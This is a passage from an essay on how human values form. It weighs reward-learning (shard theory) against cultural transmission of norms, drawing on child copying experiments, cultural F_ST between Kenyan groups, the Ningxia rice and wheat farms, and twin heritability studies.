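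*Peer presence and the emergence of conditioned reinforcement from observation* tested whether being denied an object is enough to make a child want it. The experimenters kept strings and toothpicks from three preschoolers, putting the items in a cup in front of an empty chair. They then repeated the procedure with another child in the chair. The strings and toothpicks worked as rewards only after the second procedure, so being denied them wasn't enough.

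These experiments involved only nine children in total, and they don't rule out a reward explanation. An adult gave out the discs in a setting where children did tasks, so a child who saw her peers receive them might have taken them as a sign of the adult's approval. But earlier, receiving discs for her own correct answers hadn't made her want them. She might also have envied her peers, in which case she would have lost interest if they had thrown their discs away. Wanting a disc is a modest change, because the children, unlike the girl who refuses a hamburger, didn't have to give up anything they liked.

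### Can people act on norms without weighing rewards?

Rigoli and Lennon still assume that people choose by comparing how much they value different outcomes. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, propose a model of human choice that doesn't start from this assumption. They treat people as if each had a large language model in the brain. Such a model continues a text by repeatedly picking a likely next word, and Leibo and colleagues think that people decide what to do by a similar process, which they call *predictive pattern completion*. In symbols:

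next state ~ P(next state | states so far)

The symbol ~ means that the brain draws the next state at random, favoring more likely states. When the girl sees the hamburger, the states so far include who she is, where she is and what she has seen people like her do. If those people have nearly always refused beef, the most likely next state is that she refuses it too. She doesn't have to compare the taste of the hamburger with the thought of her grandmother's disappointment.

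The theory aims to explain several features of people's standards of appropriate behaviour. These standards depend on context, which is why people behave differently with friends and at the office. They are often arbitrary, as with a ban on beef but not mutton, and they change over time. People usually follow them automatically, and express approval or disapproval of how others behave. Leibo and colleagues call these expressions *sanctions* and use them to define norms. A behaviour is normative if there is a conventional pattern, shared among strangers, of encouraging it or discouraging the alternative. A convention is something that people repeat because of precedent.

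According to shard theory, people need reward to turn knowledge into action. In Leibo and colleagues' model, prediction is enough. If they are right, a child can start following a norm as soon as she has learned the pattern.

Young children seem to infer quickly, from what someone does, what that person is trying to do or what everyone should do. When 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to complete various tasks, they did what the adult had been trying to do instead of copying the failed movements. The 3-year-olds who object to a puppet's behaviour also act as we would expect from learners that complete patterns, and they could have picked up the patterns from the remarks that Heyes thinks they learned from. But, like the children who judged actions in an alien world, they may have learned a rule without caring much about it.

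Pattern completion has the same difficulty. It explains why the girl would refuse a hamburger better than it explains why the idea of eating one bothers her. Someone can know exactly what a person like her would do and still badly want to do the opposite. Leibo and colleagues could reply that the discomfort is part of the pattern, since she has also learned how people like her feel about beef. But their account still needs approval, because norms require sanctions by their definition. A reward theorist can ask why sanctions would influence anyone who didn't find them pleasant or painful. Leibo and colleagues also say they judge their model by its usefulness and don't claim it describes what people are really like. The model therefore shows how people could follow norms without weighing rewards, but not that they do.

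### Is copying its own reward?

A reward theorist can reply to this evidence that the copier does get a reward, but an internal one. *Imitation learning based on an intrinsic motivation mechanism for efficient coding* (Triesch, 2013) describes how this might work. A learner first watches a tutor and builds a model of what the tutor's behaviour looks and sounds like. When she then acts, her brain generates a reinforcement signal that depends on how well the model captures the results. The signal is stronger the more closely she matches the tutor, so she can learn to copy without anyone's approval.

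The hidden reward could also be social. A child may copy a friend's game because playing it brings her closer to the friend, or because she imagines the friend's approval. Or copying could have been rewarded so often in the past that it has become a habit. Cigales (1995), in *Vicarious Reinforcement Is a Result of Earlier Learning*, defends a similar claim about learning from other people's rewards.

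Brain imaging provides some support for hidden rewards. In *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2020) gave people abstract fractal images as goals. The images had no history of reward, and people had seen each one only once. People could still use reaching an image as feedback to learn which actions to take, much as they use familiar rewards, and the images produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and self-control, may have helped shape those signals.

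So reward doesn't have to begin with an inborn detector for something like sugar. But this result only partly supports shard theory, because the image became rewarding after it became a goal. Similarly, the girl might get the goal of avoiding beef from her grandmother's example, and her brain might then reward her for meeting it. In that case, reward may strengthen the habit even though something else first made beef matter to her. The goals in the experiment were also temporary, and people can pursue a target during a task without caring about it afterwards.

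No experiment could refute a reward theorist who attributes every change in what someone wants to a hidden reward, so the theorist has to specify what is rewarding. Triesch proposes that it is matching another person's actions. A fairly simple test of this can be based on an example that Rigoli uses to explain imitative incentive learning. A learner watches someone press a lever to turn on a light, then gets a chain that turns on the same light when pulled. She should pull the chain if she has come to want the light, but she has no reason to if she only enjoys matching the other person's actions.

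If the hidden reward is friendship or approval, experimenters could adapt what Parkinson and colleagues did with the sugar water. After a child comes to want plastic discs by watching a friend, the experimenters could wait until the two fall out, or let her see that the friend no longer cares about discs. If she wanted the discs only as a means to friendship, she should lose interest. If she still wants them, she wants them for their own sake, though a reward theorist could say that friendship had earlier given them that value, just as sugar did for the rats' cue.

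To rule that out, experimenters would have to interfere with reward during learning. For example, they could give adults a drug that weakens dopamine signalling while the adults watch someone pursue a neutral object, then test what the adults want once the drug has worn off. If the adults still came to want the object, that would be strong evidence that people can copy a goal without reward. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret. Rigoli notes that dopamine also seems to help animals learn which events follow which, so the drug might have stopped the adults from learning what the other person was after.

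## What do differences between societies show?

The copying experiments were brief and involved symbols, discs and toothpicks. Societies differ in values that people may keep for life and make large sacrifices for. But no experimenter controls how these differences arise, so their causes are harder to identify.

Transmitted norms could explain why people with similar inborn reward circuits grow up to value different things in different societies, but so could differences in what is rewarding where they live. Suppose farmers in a wet valley share an irrigation channel, while each farmer on a dry hillside depends only on rain. Children in the valley could learn from good and bad harvests to care about getting on with their neighbours. The valley's values would then differ from the hillside's even if nobody had taught or copied them.

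Kelly and De Block describe a similar contrast between "transmitted" and "evoked" culture. In theories of evoked culture, natural selection has prepared people for several kinds of environment, and local conditions bring out different responses. According to one such theory, signs of infectious disease make people favour collectivist values, which emphasise close ties and duties to the group. Shard theorists would explain such differences by reward learning instead of prepared responses. In either case, values should depend on local conditions, regardless of ancestry.

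Culture can also create the conditions that people respond to. Nettle and Heintz, in *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, point out that chairs in Japan are lower than standard European ones, so people there sit closer to the ground without having learned to do so from other people.

Many local rewards and punishments enforce norms. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) describes how the Turkana, livestock herders in northern Kenya, beat and fine warriors who show cowardice in cattle raids. Only rewards that don't depend on norms, such as the size of a harvest, offer an alternative explanation to cultural transmission.

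### How much do neighbouring groups differ?

Biologists measure how much populations differ genetically with a statistic called F_ST, the share of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups:

F_ST = variance between groups ÷ total variance

Nautilus' *The Cultural Distances Between Us* gives the example of one population with only blue eyes and another with only brown eyes. All the variation in eye colour is between the two populations, so F_ST is 1. If both had the same mix of colours, F_ST would be 0. Researchers can apply the same mathematics to norms by treating each survey question like a gene.

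For a yes-or-no trait in two groups of equal size, the formula becomes:

F_ST = (p₁ − p₂)² ÷ 4p̄(1 − p̄)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people with the trait in each group, and p̄ is the average of the two. If 70 per cent of people in one village avoid beef and 30 per cent do in the next, F_ST is 0.4² ÷ (4 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.16.

Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope*, found that cultural F_ST between neighbouring populations was roughly ten times as large as genetic F_ST. They took their cultural data from the World Values Survey, a survey of people's attitudes and beliefs in many countries.

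Countries have governments and school systems that may make their citizens more alike, so Handley and Mathew studied smaller societies. They asked 759 people from four Kenyan ethnic groups, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, about 49 norms on matters such as raiding, crime and family life. Cultural F_ST between the groups ranged from 0.087 to 0.215. For comparison, they cite a study of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in which the largest genetic F_ST was 0.002.

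The table translates these figures into a trait that half of all people have, in two groups of equal size.

| Comparison | F_ST | Share with the trait in one group | Share in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes, most different pair in the Congolese study | 0.002 | 52% | 48% |
| Norms, most similar pair of Kenyan ethnic groups | 0.087 | 65% | 35% |
| Norms, most different pair of Kenyan ethnic groups | 0.215 | 73% | 27% |

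Migration can explain why the genetic differences are so small. Suppose two villages exchange 5 per cent of their people in every generation. Migrants bring their genes with them, so any genetic difference between the villages shrinks by 10 per cent each generation. After ten generations, about 35 per cent of the difference remains, and F_ST, which depends on its square, has fallen to about 12 per cent of its original value. But if the migrants adopt the norms of their new village, the same migration leaves the cultural difference intact. Bell and colleagues note that cultural differences can persist in this way even when successful groups routinely absorb the members of failed ones.

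These figures make it unlikely that genes explain most differences in norms between neighbouring groups. F_ST would be the same whether the differences came from transmission or from local rewards, so it can't distinguish between the two. The four Kenyan groups all live by herding on adjacent stretches of dry savanna, so their surroundings probably reward fairly similar behaviour. This is some evidence for transmission, but the groups also differ in size and military strength, which could affect which behaviour is rewarded.

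Handley and Mathew also told people 16 short stories in which a character could help or harm someone, and asked whether the character should cooperate. People generally favoured cooperation more when the two characters came from groups with similar norms. When the cultural difference between the groups (F_ST) rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that people would endorse cooperation nearly halved. But the Rendille endorsed cooperation with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, even though their norms are closer to those of other Rendille. Handley and Mathew explain that the Rendille are few and militarily weak, and depend on friendly relations with the stronger Samburu. Their generosity seems to reflect this situation, although elders may have made it a norm to be generous to the Samburu.

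Ross and Atkinson (2016) object in *Cultural differentiation does not entail group-level structure* that a high cultural F_ST needn't mean there is a barrier between groups. Norms may change gradually across a region, as many gene frequencies do. In the Kenyan data, geographic distance and cultural F_ST correlated at 0.93. This is a serious problem for theories of competition between cultural groups, but it matters less here, because genes don't explain a gradual change in norms any better than a sudden one.

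A more direct challenge is that the frequencies of particular gene variants can differ greatly between societies even when the average genetic F_ST is low. *Genetic predictors of cultural values variation between societies* (Marcus and Cetin, 2023) studied two variable stretches of a gene involved in transporting serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. The frequency of one variant ranged from 26 per cent in Germany to 85 per cent in Singapore, which by the formula above gives an F_ST of about 0.35. Across 53 countries, the two stretches accounted for 23.6 per cent of the variation in monumentalism, roughly how much a culture values pride and an unchanging self, after controls for environmental influences. They accounted for none of the variation in individualism.

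Results like this are hard to interpret because populations inherit genes and norms from many of the same ancestors. *Ancestry, Language and Culture* discusses evidence that countries' values differ more when their populations are more genetically distant, even after adjusting for language and geography. But the norms of populations that separated longer ago have also had more time to diverge. A gene can therefore correlate with a country's values without affecting them.

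### Do games reveal norms or incentives?

People may endorse a norm in a survey and ignore it when money is at stake. Around 2000, Joseph Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists tested this by running the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other player rejects the split, neither gets anything.

Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to more than half among the whalers of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and had more to gain from working with people outside their families. The Lamalera whalers need crews and share the catch, while a Machiguenga family can do most of its work alone.

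Cultural-evolution theorists see these results as evidence of different norms of fairness, but a shard theorist can explain them equally well. Whalers who are generous to their crewmates keep getting whale meat, so they may learn to be generous and then behave the same way in an unfamiliar game. The games show that people in different societies treat strangers differently, but they don't show how those differences arose.

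A comparison within one city makes local conditions look more important. *Neighborhood Deprivation Negatively Impacts Children's Prosocial Behavior* describes an earlier study in which adults from two neighbourhoods of Newcastle, England, played the dictator game. In this game, one player decides how much to give another, who has no say. People from the very deprived neighbourhood gave much less than people from the more affluent one, and the gap was about ten times the largest differences in previous cross-cultural research.

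The two neighbourhoods share a language and a government, so national culture can't explain the gap. The study is good evidence that we shouldn't treat a country as a single culture. But it doesn't show that hardship directly affects people's values, because neighbourhoods can have their own norms, people partly choose where to live, and the same sum of money matters more to someone who has very little.

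*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* reports that the overall amount people gave in games varied from nation to nation, but how much they favoured compatriots varied little. Comparing societies can provide evidence only about the values that differ, and the values they share may have a different origin.

### When do children begin to differ?

If norms explain why adults in different societies share differently, children in those societies should start to share differently as they become sensitive to norms. *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2020) tested this in eight societies. People's judgments of the right thing to do predicted how prosocially (helpfully and generously) adults in their society behaved. Children became responsive to unfamiliar norms in middle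 childhood, in much the same way everywhere, and differences in prosocial behaviour between societies emerged at the same time.

Other studies suggest a similar age. Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026) report in *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* that earlier research found differences in generosity between societies growing from around age 7 to 10. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020) examined 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies. The children began to punish selfishness towards others in middle childhood, and this behaviour developed similarly across societies.

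The timing fits the transmission of norms, but a reward theorist could also account for it. Even if children's experiences differ from birth, the effects of different rewards may take years to add up to a noticeable difference in behaviour. Many children also take on more work or go to school in middle childhood, which changes what is rewarding. A reward theorist would find it harder to explain why adults' opinions about what is right predict behaviour so well, though people may form such opinions partly by watching what others already do.

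Children may also know a norm before they have fully internalised it. Lew-Levy and colleagues cite an experiment in which German children aged 6 to 9 were more likely to share a reward when told to share as they thought they ought to than when told to share as they wished. A child's generosity in a game could therefore reflect what she thinks the adult running it expects.

Lew-Levy and colleagues studied two peoples who live side by side in villages in the Republic of the Congo. The BaYaka are foragers who believe that anyone with food has a duty to share it. The Bandongo fish and farm, and their sharing depends more on family and status. The two peoples also exchange food and labour, and have norms for doing so. In the experiment, each participant chose between keeping two sweets and giving one to an anonymous person, first from one ethnic group and then from the other.

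To estimate when children had learned to share like adults, Lew-Levy and colleagues fitted the results from 179 children and adults to a curve:

P(share) = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) ÷ (1 + e^(−b(x − a)))

Here x is age, p₀ is the chance that an infant would share, and p₁ is the chance that an adult would. The change is half complete at age a, and b determines how quickly it happens. It is 95 per cent complete at about a + 3/b. For example, if a is 8 and b is 1, the change is half complete at age 8 and about 95 per cent complete at 11.

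Lew-Levy and colleagues had predicted that children would learn the norms for sharing within their own group before those for sharing between groups, because most dealings between the groups begin in adolescence. But children acquired both sets of norms in middle childhood. This is also a problem for a simple reward theory, which would predict later learning where children have less practice. The children could have learned by watching their parents. The study can't confirm that infants from both peoples start with the same chance of sharing, because its model assumes that they do.

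The adults' interviews suggest that the two peoples also learn differently. Bandongo adults mostly said they had learned to share through instruction, while BaYaka adults mostly mentioned observation and imitation. Reward and punishment may also contribute. Among the neighbouring Aka, carers may withhold food from a child who refuses to share, gossip about her, insult her or hit her.

Programmes in which children spend time with new adults provide some of the best evidence that people can change children's generosity. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* cites a mentoring programme in middle childhood that made children more prosocial than a control group, an effect that was still present two years later. Mentors give children affection and approval as well as an example to imitate, so their success is compatible with almost every theory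 of how values form.

### What do migrants keep?

Migrants bring their old norms to a place with different rewards, so studying them can help separate the effects of norms from those of local conditions. Migrants should come to resemble their new neighbours if values come mainly from local rewards, but should keep traces of the old country's values if families transmit them.

Migrants' children born in the new country provide a better test than migrants themselves. Kelly and De Block note that, according to defenders of evoked culture, behaviour that an environment brings out early in life can persist after that environment has gone. A woman who keeps her old values after emigrating may therefore be showing the effects of childhood conditions that her daughter never experienced.

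In 2009 the economists Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli published a study of American-born women with immigrant fathers, using data from the 1970 census. The women tended to have more children if their fathers came from countries with higher birth rates in 1950, and to work more if their fathers came from countries where more women worked that year. All of them faced American wages, laws and prices, so conditions in their fathers' countries can't have affected them directly.

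But these women also inherited their parents' genes, and perhaps their wealth and education. Emigrants aren't a random sample of their compatriots. And many of the women lived among people of the same origin, who could have rewarded them for having large families. Fernández and Fogli found that the influence of the ancestral country was stronger for ethnic groups whose members tended to live in the same neighbourhoods. This suggests that norms last longer when the people who enforce them migrate too, as we would expect if social approval builds values.

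A daughter might also have many children without valuing a large family, for example because her mother helps to look after them or because she knows less about contraception. Studies of migrants' attitudes, such as how far they trust strangers, are closer to measuring values. But they have similar confounds, and people who face discrimination may also have good reason to be distrustful.

The explanation for high cultural F_ST depends on migrants adopting new norms, which they can do while keeping some old ones. Lew-Levy and colleagues mention that children of the Matsigenka (also spelled Machiguenga) in Peru adopted the norms of their Mestizo neighbours, mostly through contact at school. A girl may learn one value from her classmates and keep another that her family still cares about.

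### What happens when a government assigns the crop?

The strongest evidence for local conditions comes from two state farms in Ningxia, in northern China. Growing rice in flooded paddies takes about twice as much labour as growing wheat. Rice farmers often had to share irrigation systems, and sometimes had to flood and drain their fields at the same time as each other, according to *Relationship between rice farming and polygenic scores potentially linked to agriculture*. According to the "rice theory", this dependence on one another made rice-growing societies more collectivist.

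People in China's rice-growing south are more collectivist on many measures than people in the wheat-growing north, but the regions also differ in climate, history and genes. *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic* (Talhelm and Dong, 2024) studies two farms, Lianhu and Qukou, where these differences are largely absent. The government founded them 56 kilometres apart in the mid-1950s, and their weather was nearly the same. Lianhu grew rice, but Qukou grew wheat because most of its land was too far above the Yellow River to irrigate economically.

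Officials sent veterans, city youths and other citizens to the farms without much regard for their skills or wishes. In 1960, for instance, they sent almost equal numbers of young people from the rice-growing province of Zhejiang to each farm. But of the 234 farmers in the study, only one was born in a mainly rice-growing province, and 98 per cent of their parents came from wheat-growing provinces. So the rice farmers are unlikely to have brought a rice culture with them.

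Talhelm and Dong gave the farmers three tasks. In one, they drew circles to represent themselves and their family or friends. People in individualist cultures tend to draw themselves larger. In another, they said how they would reward or punish a friend and a stranger who had been honest or dishonest in a business deal. In the last, they chose which two of three things belonged together. Given a rabbit, a carrot and a cat, for example, they could pair the rabbit with the carrot, which it eats, or with the cat, which is also an animal. People in collectivist cultures more often choose pairs with a practical relationship, like the rabbit and the carrot.

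In the table, r measures the strength of the association from 0 to 1. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the farms were really the same.

| Task | Rice farmers compared with wheat farmers | r | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing self and family | Drew themselves less large | 0.18 | 0.010 |
| Drawing self and friends | No clear difference | 0.07 | 0.377 |
| Friend and stranger | Favoured the friend more | 0.18 | 0.009 |
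| Choosing pairs | Chose more practical relationships | 0.15 | 0.025 |

These effects are small. An r of 0.18 means that the farm accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation between people. But the effects aren't trivial beside other cultural differences. The two groups of farmers differed by $24 in how they treated friends compared with strangers, while students in the United States and Singapore differed by $50 in an earlier study. The farmers' difference came mainly from rice farmers punishing the dishonest stranger more harshly. Of the three tasks, the one about friends and strangers comes closest to measuring a value, since pairing a rabbit with a carrot doesn't show what a person cares about.

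The results are also somewhat fragile. Talhelm and Dong didn't register their analysis in advance, and they recruited volunteers through the farms' division leaders instead of drawing a random sample. The difference in choosing pairs disappears without adjusting for characteristics such as age and mothers' education (r = 0.04, p = 0.52). Talhelm and Dong added the family drawing after the first few farmers struggled to think of friends, and only the family drawing produced a clear difference.

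The larger problem is that the 234 farmers came from only two farms. Any other difference between the farms, such as the soil or the character of an early leader, could look like an effect of rice. Models of cultural evolution also imply that isolated communities can settle on different norms by chance. The differences match those between northern and southern China, which is reassuring, but a convincing replication would need several more pairs of farms. Talhelm and Dong returned a year later and found that the rice farmers compared themselves with others more, but this was a new measure on the same two farms, so it doesn't solve the problem.

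If the result holds up, a way of making a living can change what people care about within about 70 years, without a long tradition behind it. That favours local rewards as the original source of the difference, but it doesn't show that each farmer learned from those rewards alone. Almost three-quarters of the participants had grown up on the farms, so the first settlers may have developed norms that suited rice and passed them on.

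Talhelm and Dong used a water shortage to try to separate these possibilities. Since 2000 the rice farm has rotated about a third of its farmers onto dryland crops each year. In the year of the study, 38 per cent of the participants there hadn't grown rice, but how much rice people had grown that year didn't predict their answers. Talhelm and Dong conclude that collectivism doesn't require recent experience of growing rice and may persist through community norms.

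We can't learn much from the rotation about the effects of longer experience. Because everyone takes turns, a farmer growing wheat this year has probably spent about as many years in the paddies as her neighbour. If reward shaped their values over decades, we would expect the two to give similar answers. The finding counts against the theory that values track this year's rewards, but neither shard theorists nor cultural-evolution theorists hold that theory.

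People who have never farmed are more informative. Talhelm and Dong cite differences between rice and wheat regions among university students and Starbucks customers, and *Middle School Students From China's Rice Area Show More Adaptive Creativity* reports regional differences among schoolchildren. Rice farming can't have rewarded these people directly, so other people or institutions must have passed something on. But the regions also differ in history and genes, a problem that comparing the two farms avoids.

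The rice farm itself could provide a better test. Its teachers and shopkeepers live among rice farmers but don't depend on a shared harvest, so if they favour friends as strongly as the farmers do, the community's norms are probably responsible. If the water shortage ever forces the farm to give up rice for good, researchers could also study children born afterwards. These children should grow up much like those on the wheat farm if local rewards alone shape their values, but transmitted norms could keep them more loyal to their friends long after rice farming ends.

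## How far do innate drives limit what culture can teach?

On the two farms in Ningxia, people who grew the same crop under the same local norms still differed a great deal, and genes may explain some of those differences. If so, children have some dispositions that come from neither reward learning nor culture.

### Is shard theory a blank-slate theory?

In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory is a relatively "Blank Slate" account of values, because it seems to give everyone the same few crude rewards and leave all the differences between people to experience. He didn't mean that Pope and Turner think the mind starts out completely empty. Even the most radical behaviourists of the twentieth century accepted a few inborn rewards, such as sweetness.

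Miller argued that this conflicts with findings from behaviour genetics, the study of how genetic differences relate to differences in behaviour. A 2015 review of twin research covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, and the average heritability was 49 per cent. Miller listed evidence that religiosity, political conservatism, vegetarianism and many other traits that involve values are heritable.

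Miller also pointed out that heritability often rises with age. For intelligence, it is about 20 per cent in infancy and about 80 per cent in adulthood. He reasoned that if genes set up the reward circuitry before birth and experience then took over, heritability should fall as people accumulate experience.

Miller also rejected Turner's argument that genes can't locate learned concepts. He argued that genes build hands and immune systems through processes nobody fully understands, so our failure to imagine how they could build a fear of death doesn't show that they can't. But building a hand doesn't require genes to locate a learned concept, so the comparison doesn't address Turner's argument. Turner accepts that natural selection can favour people who avoid death, and questions only how it does so.

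The evidence on heritability is a more serious challenge, because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of how genes build brains.

### What twin studies have found

Researchers usually estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar conditions, any extra resemblance between identical twins should come from their extra genetic resemblance. In the simplest version, where r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ is the correlation between fraternal twins:

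genes = 2(r₁ − r₂)

shared environment = 2r₂ − r₁

everything else = 1 − r₁

The shared environment is whatever makes siblings more alike because they grew up together, such as their parents' rules. "Everything else" covers individual experience, luck and measurement error.

Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, cite twin correlations for two political attitudes from an earlier study. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for security and established conventions over social change. Its correlation was 0.88 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins, so the formulas give 56 per cent of the variation to genes, 32 per cent to the shared environment and 12 per cent to everything else. Social dominance orientation is a preference for a society where some groups rank above others. Its correlations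 were 0.66 and 0.62, which gives 8 per cent to genes, 58 per cent to the shared environment and 34 per cent to everything else.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the shared environment. The twins' parents resembled each other in both attitudes (the correlations were 0.45 and 0.42). When similar people marry, their fraternal twins tend to share more than half of the relevant genes, and the formulas wrongly count the extra resemblance as an effect of the home. The estimates for the shared environment fell when the researchers adjusted for this.

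The table's figures for children come from Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, who asked 174 pairs of 7-year-old Israeli twins to sort pictures by how important the activities in them were. That paper also cites the estimates for religious values, which come from a study that followed its participants into adulthood. The ranges for political attitudes come from Kandler, Instinske and Bell's summary of earlier research.

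| Value or attitude | Genes | Shared environment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others, age 7 | 29% | 0% | 71% |
| Power and achievement, age 7 | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| Tradition, conformity and security, age 7 | 31% | 0% | 69% |
| Openness to change, age 7 | 0% | 19% | 81% |
| Religious values, adolescence | 29% | 44% | 27% |
| Religious values, young adulthood | 41% | 37% | 22% |
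| Right-wing authoritarianism | 30–50% | 10–30% | The rest |
| Social dominance orientation | About 30% | About 10% | About 60% |

The children's percentages are rough, since only 62 of the pairs were identical twins. But other studies also found that values are partly heritable. *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values* (Knafo and Spinath) estimated heritabilities of 28 to 55 per cent in 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviews all the published twin studies of values and reports statistically significant heritabilities of 24.5 to 85.7 per cent. The shared environment generally had a weaker effect than genes.

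A common objection to twin studies is that people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, which would inflate the estimates of genetic influence. Researchers have tested this with twins whose parents were wrong about whether they were identical or fraternal. According to *Heritability*, an explainer by Byrnes, the results suggest that the assumption behind twin studies is at least reasonable, but don't justify much confidence in the exact percentages.

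Twin studies can't fully separate genetic from cultural inheritance within a family, so some researchers also include the twins' parents. *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath, 2016) did this with 399 twin pairs aged 7 to 11. It found that children's values resembled their parents' mainly because of shared genes, and found no evidence that parents made their children's values more like their own in any other way.

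This seems to count against the example of the girl who learned to refuse beef from her grandmother's smiles. If approval at home shapes values, and families approve of different things, children from the same home should end up more alike than their genes alone would make them. One answer is that families in the same society mostly approve of the same things. Another is that the girl's refusal is a religious value, and the home does seem to matter a good deal for religious values. *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency* likewise mentions attitudes as a possible exception to the rule that the shared environment has little effect on adults.

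In data from 1,440 German families, Kandler and colleagues found mixed evidence that parents shape their children's political attitudes. Parents passed on authoritarianism by non-genetic means, but the study found no such effect for social dominance. Environments that twins shared with each other but not with their other siblings also mattered for both attitudes. For authoritarianism, these environments were important among adult twins but not among 15-year-olds. People of the same age may therefore influence a twin's politics after she has left home, which is consistent with cultural transmission, but not from parent to child.

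### How a heritable value can still come from culture

The modest role that the twin estimates seem to leave for culture may be an underestimate, because nearly all such studies compare people within one society. A norm that everyone in a society shares can't explain why its members differ, so it doesn't count as shared environment, however strongly it affects them all.

Suppose we measure how much people in two societies value obedience to their elders, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person's score is

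score = society's average + g + e

where g is the effect of her genes and e is the effect of her individual experience. The average is 40 in the first society and 60 in the second, because the second has stricter norms. Within each society, g and e both have a variance of 50 and are independent of each other. Heritability is then

50 ÷ (50 + 50) = 50 per cent

in both. The range of genetic effects is the same in the two societies, so the whole 20-point gap is cultural.

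Suppose identical twins are separated at birth and one is brought up in each society. If their genes add 5 points and their individual experiences add nothing, one twin scores 45 and the other scores 65. Their genes make each twin a little more obedient than her neighbours, but the sisters are still 20 points apart.

A twin study in the first society would not detect those 20 points. If researchers instead drew equal numbers of pairs from both societies, the gap would add 10² = 100 to the variance, bringing it to 200. Without any change in the people themselves, the genes' share would fall to 25 per cent and the shared environment's share would rise from 0 to 50 per cent.

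Average height can change quickly even though height is highly heritable. *How much variation in human behavior is due to variation* (2021) mentions that the average height of Japanese people rose by three to four inches in about thirty years, too quickly for genetic change to explain. Attitudes can change even faster. Gallup found that 27 per cent of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage in 1996 and 70 per cent did in 2021.

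The example doesn't prove that real gaps between societies are cultural. We can't determine that from heritability within each society, so we have to rely on evidence from neighbouring peoples, migrants and assigned crops.

Heritability can also include effects that depend on norms. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that despises red-haired children, starves them and keeps them out of good schools. Genes for red hair would then be associated with low test scores, and a twin study would correctly count this as heritability. Values could be heritable in a similar way. If a society encourages tall boys to fight and small boys to avoid trouble, courage will be partly heritable even if no gene affects the brain's response to danger. In *The heritability fallacy*, Moore and Shenk (2016) go further and argue that heritability gives no information about how much genes or the environment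 contribute to a trait's development.

That goes a little too far for our purposes. A heritability well above zero does mean that genetic differences somehow lead to differences in the trait in that population, and a theory of values should be able to explain how. But we can't infer from it how many of a person's values came from her culture.

### Culture can change heritability itself

Ryutaro Uchiyama, Rachel Spicer and Michael Muthukrishna took this argument further in *Cultural evolution of genetic heritability* (2022). Behaviour geneticists have long accepted that heritability varies between populations, and Uchiyama and colleagues wanted to predict when it should rise or fall.

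Heritability depends partly on how quickly innovations appear and spread. In the first society in the example, genes and individual experience each contribute a variance of 50. If a few families adopt a new religion and others don't, the environmental variance might rise to 150, and heritability falls to 50 ÷ 200, or 25 per cent. Once everyone has adopted the religion, or the same schools have taught everyone the same things, the environmental variance might drop to 25, and heritability rises to 50 ÷ 75, or about 67 per cent. Heritability can therefore be high in a society because its culture reaches everyone so effectively.

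Culture can also hide or expose genetic effects. Clothing, sunscreen and vitamin supplements serve some of the same functions as skin pigment, so genes for pigmentation affect people's health less where these are common. Norms can probably do the same for values. In a village where nobody eats beef, genetic differences have no effect on who eats it. If the taboo weakens, the first people to eat beef may be those whose genes make them curious or indifferent to gossip. Avoiding beef would then become heritable, although the villagers' genes had not changed.

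A twin study in Germany or Israel therefore gives a poor estimate for a village in Fiji. Most twin studies come from rich countries, where the range of environments may be unusually narrow or wide, depending on the value in question. Researchers would need comparable studies in many more societies to test the predictions properly.

### Genes that tune learning

Pope and Turner were surprised that Miller read them as blank-slate theorists. Pope roughly guessed that genes explain about half of the variance in a typical trait, including values. He questioned the assumption that inborn reward circuitry is the same in everyone. Breeders have produced tame foxes by selecting the friendliest animals in each generation, which suggests that the foxes already differed genetically in what they found rewarding.

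Turner compared values to mathematical ability, which is also heritable. Natural selection can't have encoded algebra in the genome, but genes might affect how quickly people learn, or the initial wiring of the brain region that ends up handling mathematics. He expects similar explanations for the heritability of people's biases. For instance, genes could make someone cautious by making her learn faster from punishment, without specifying what she should be cautious of.

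The girls in the two villages show how this could work. Let each girl's reward be

r = taste + w × approval

where w is how much other people's approval affects her. In a village that forbids beef, eating it brings +1 for taste and −3 for approval. A girl with w = 1 gets 1 − 3 = −2 and comes to dislike beef. Her sister has inherited w = 0.2, so she gets 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 and goes on liking it. The norm takes hold only if w is above a third.

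| | Village that forbids beef | Village that forbids pork |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | Dislikes beef | Dislikes pork |
| w = 0.2 | Likes both | Likes both |

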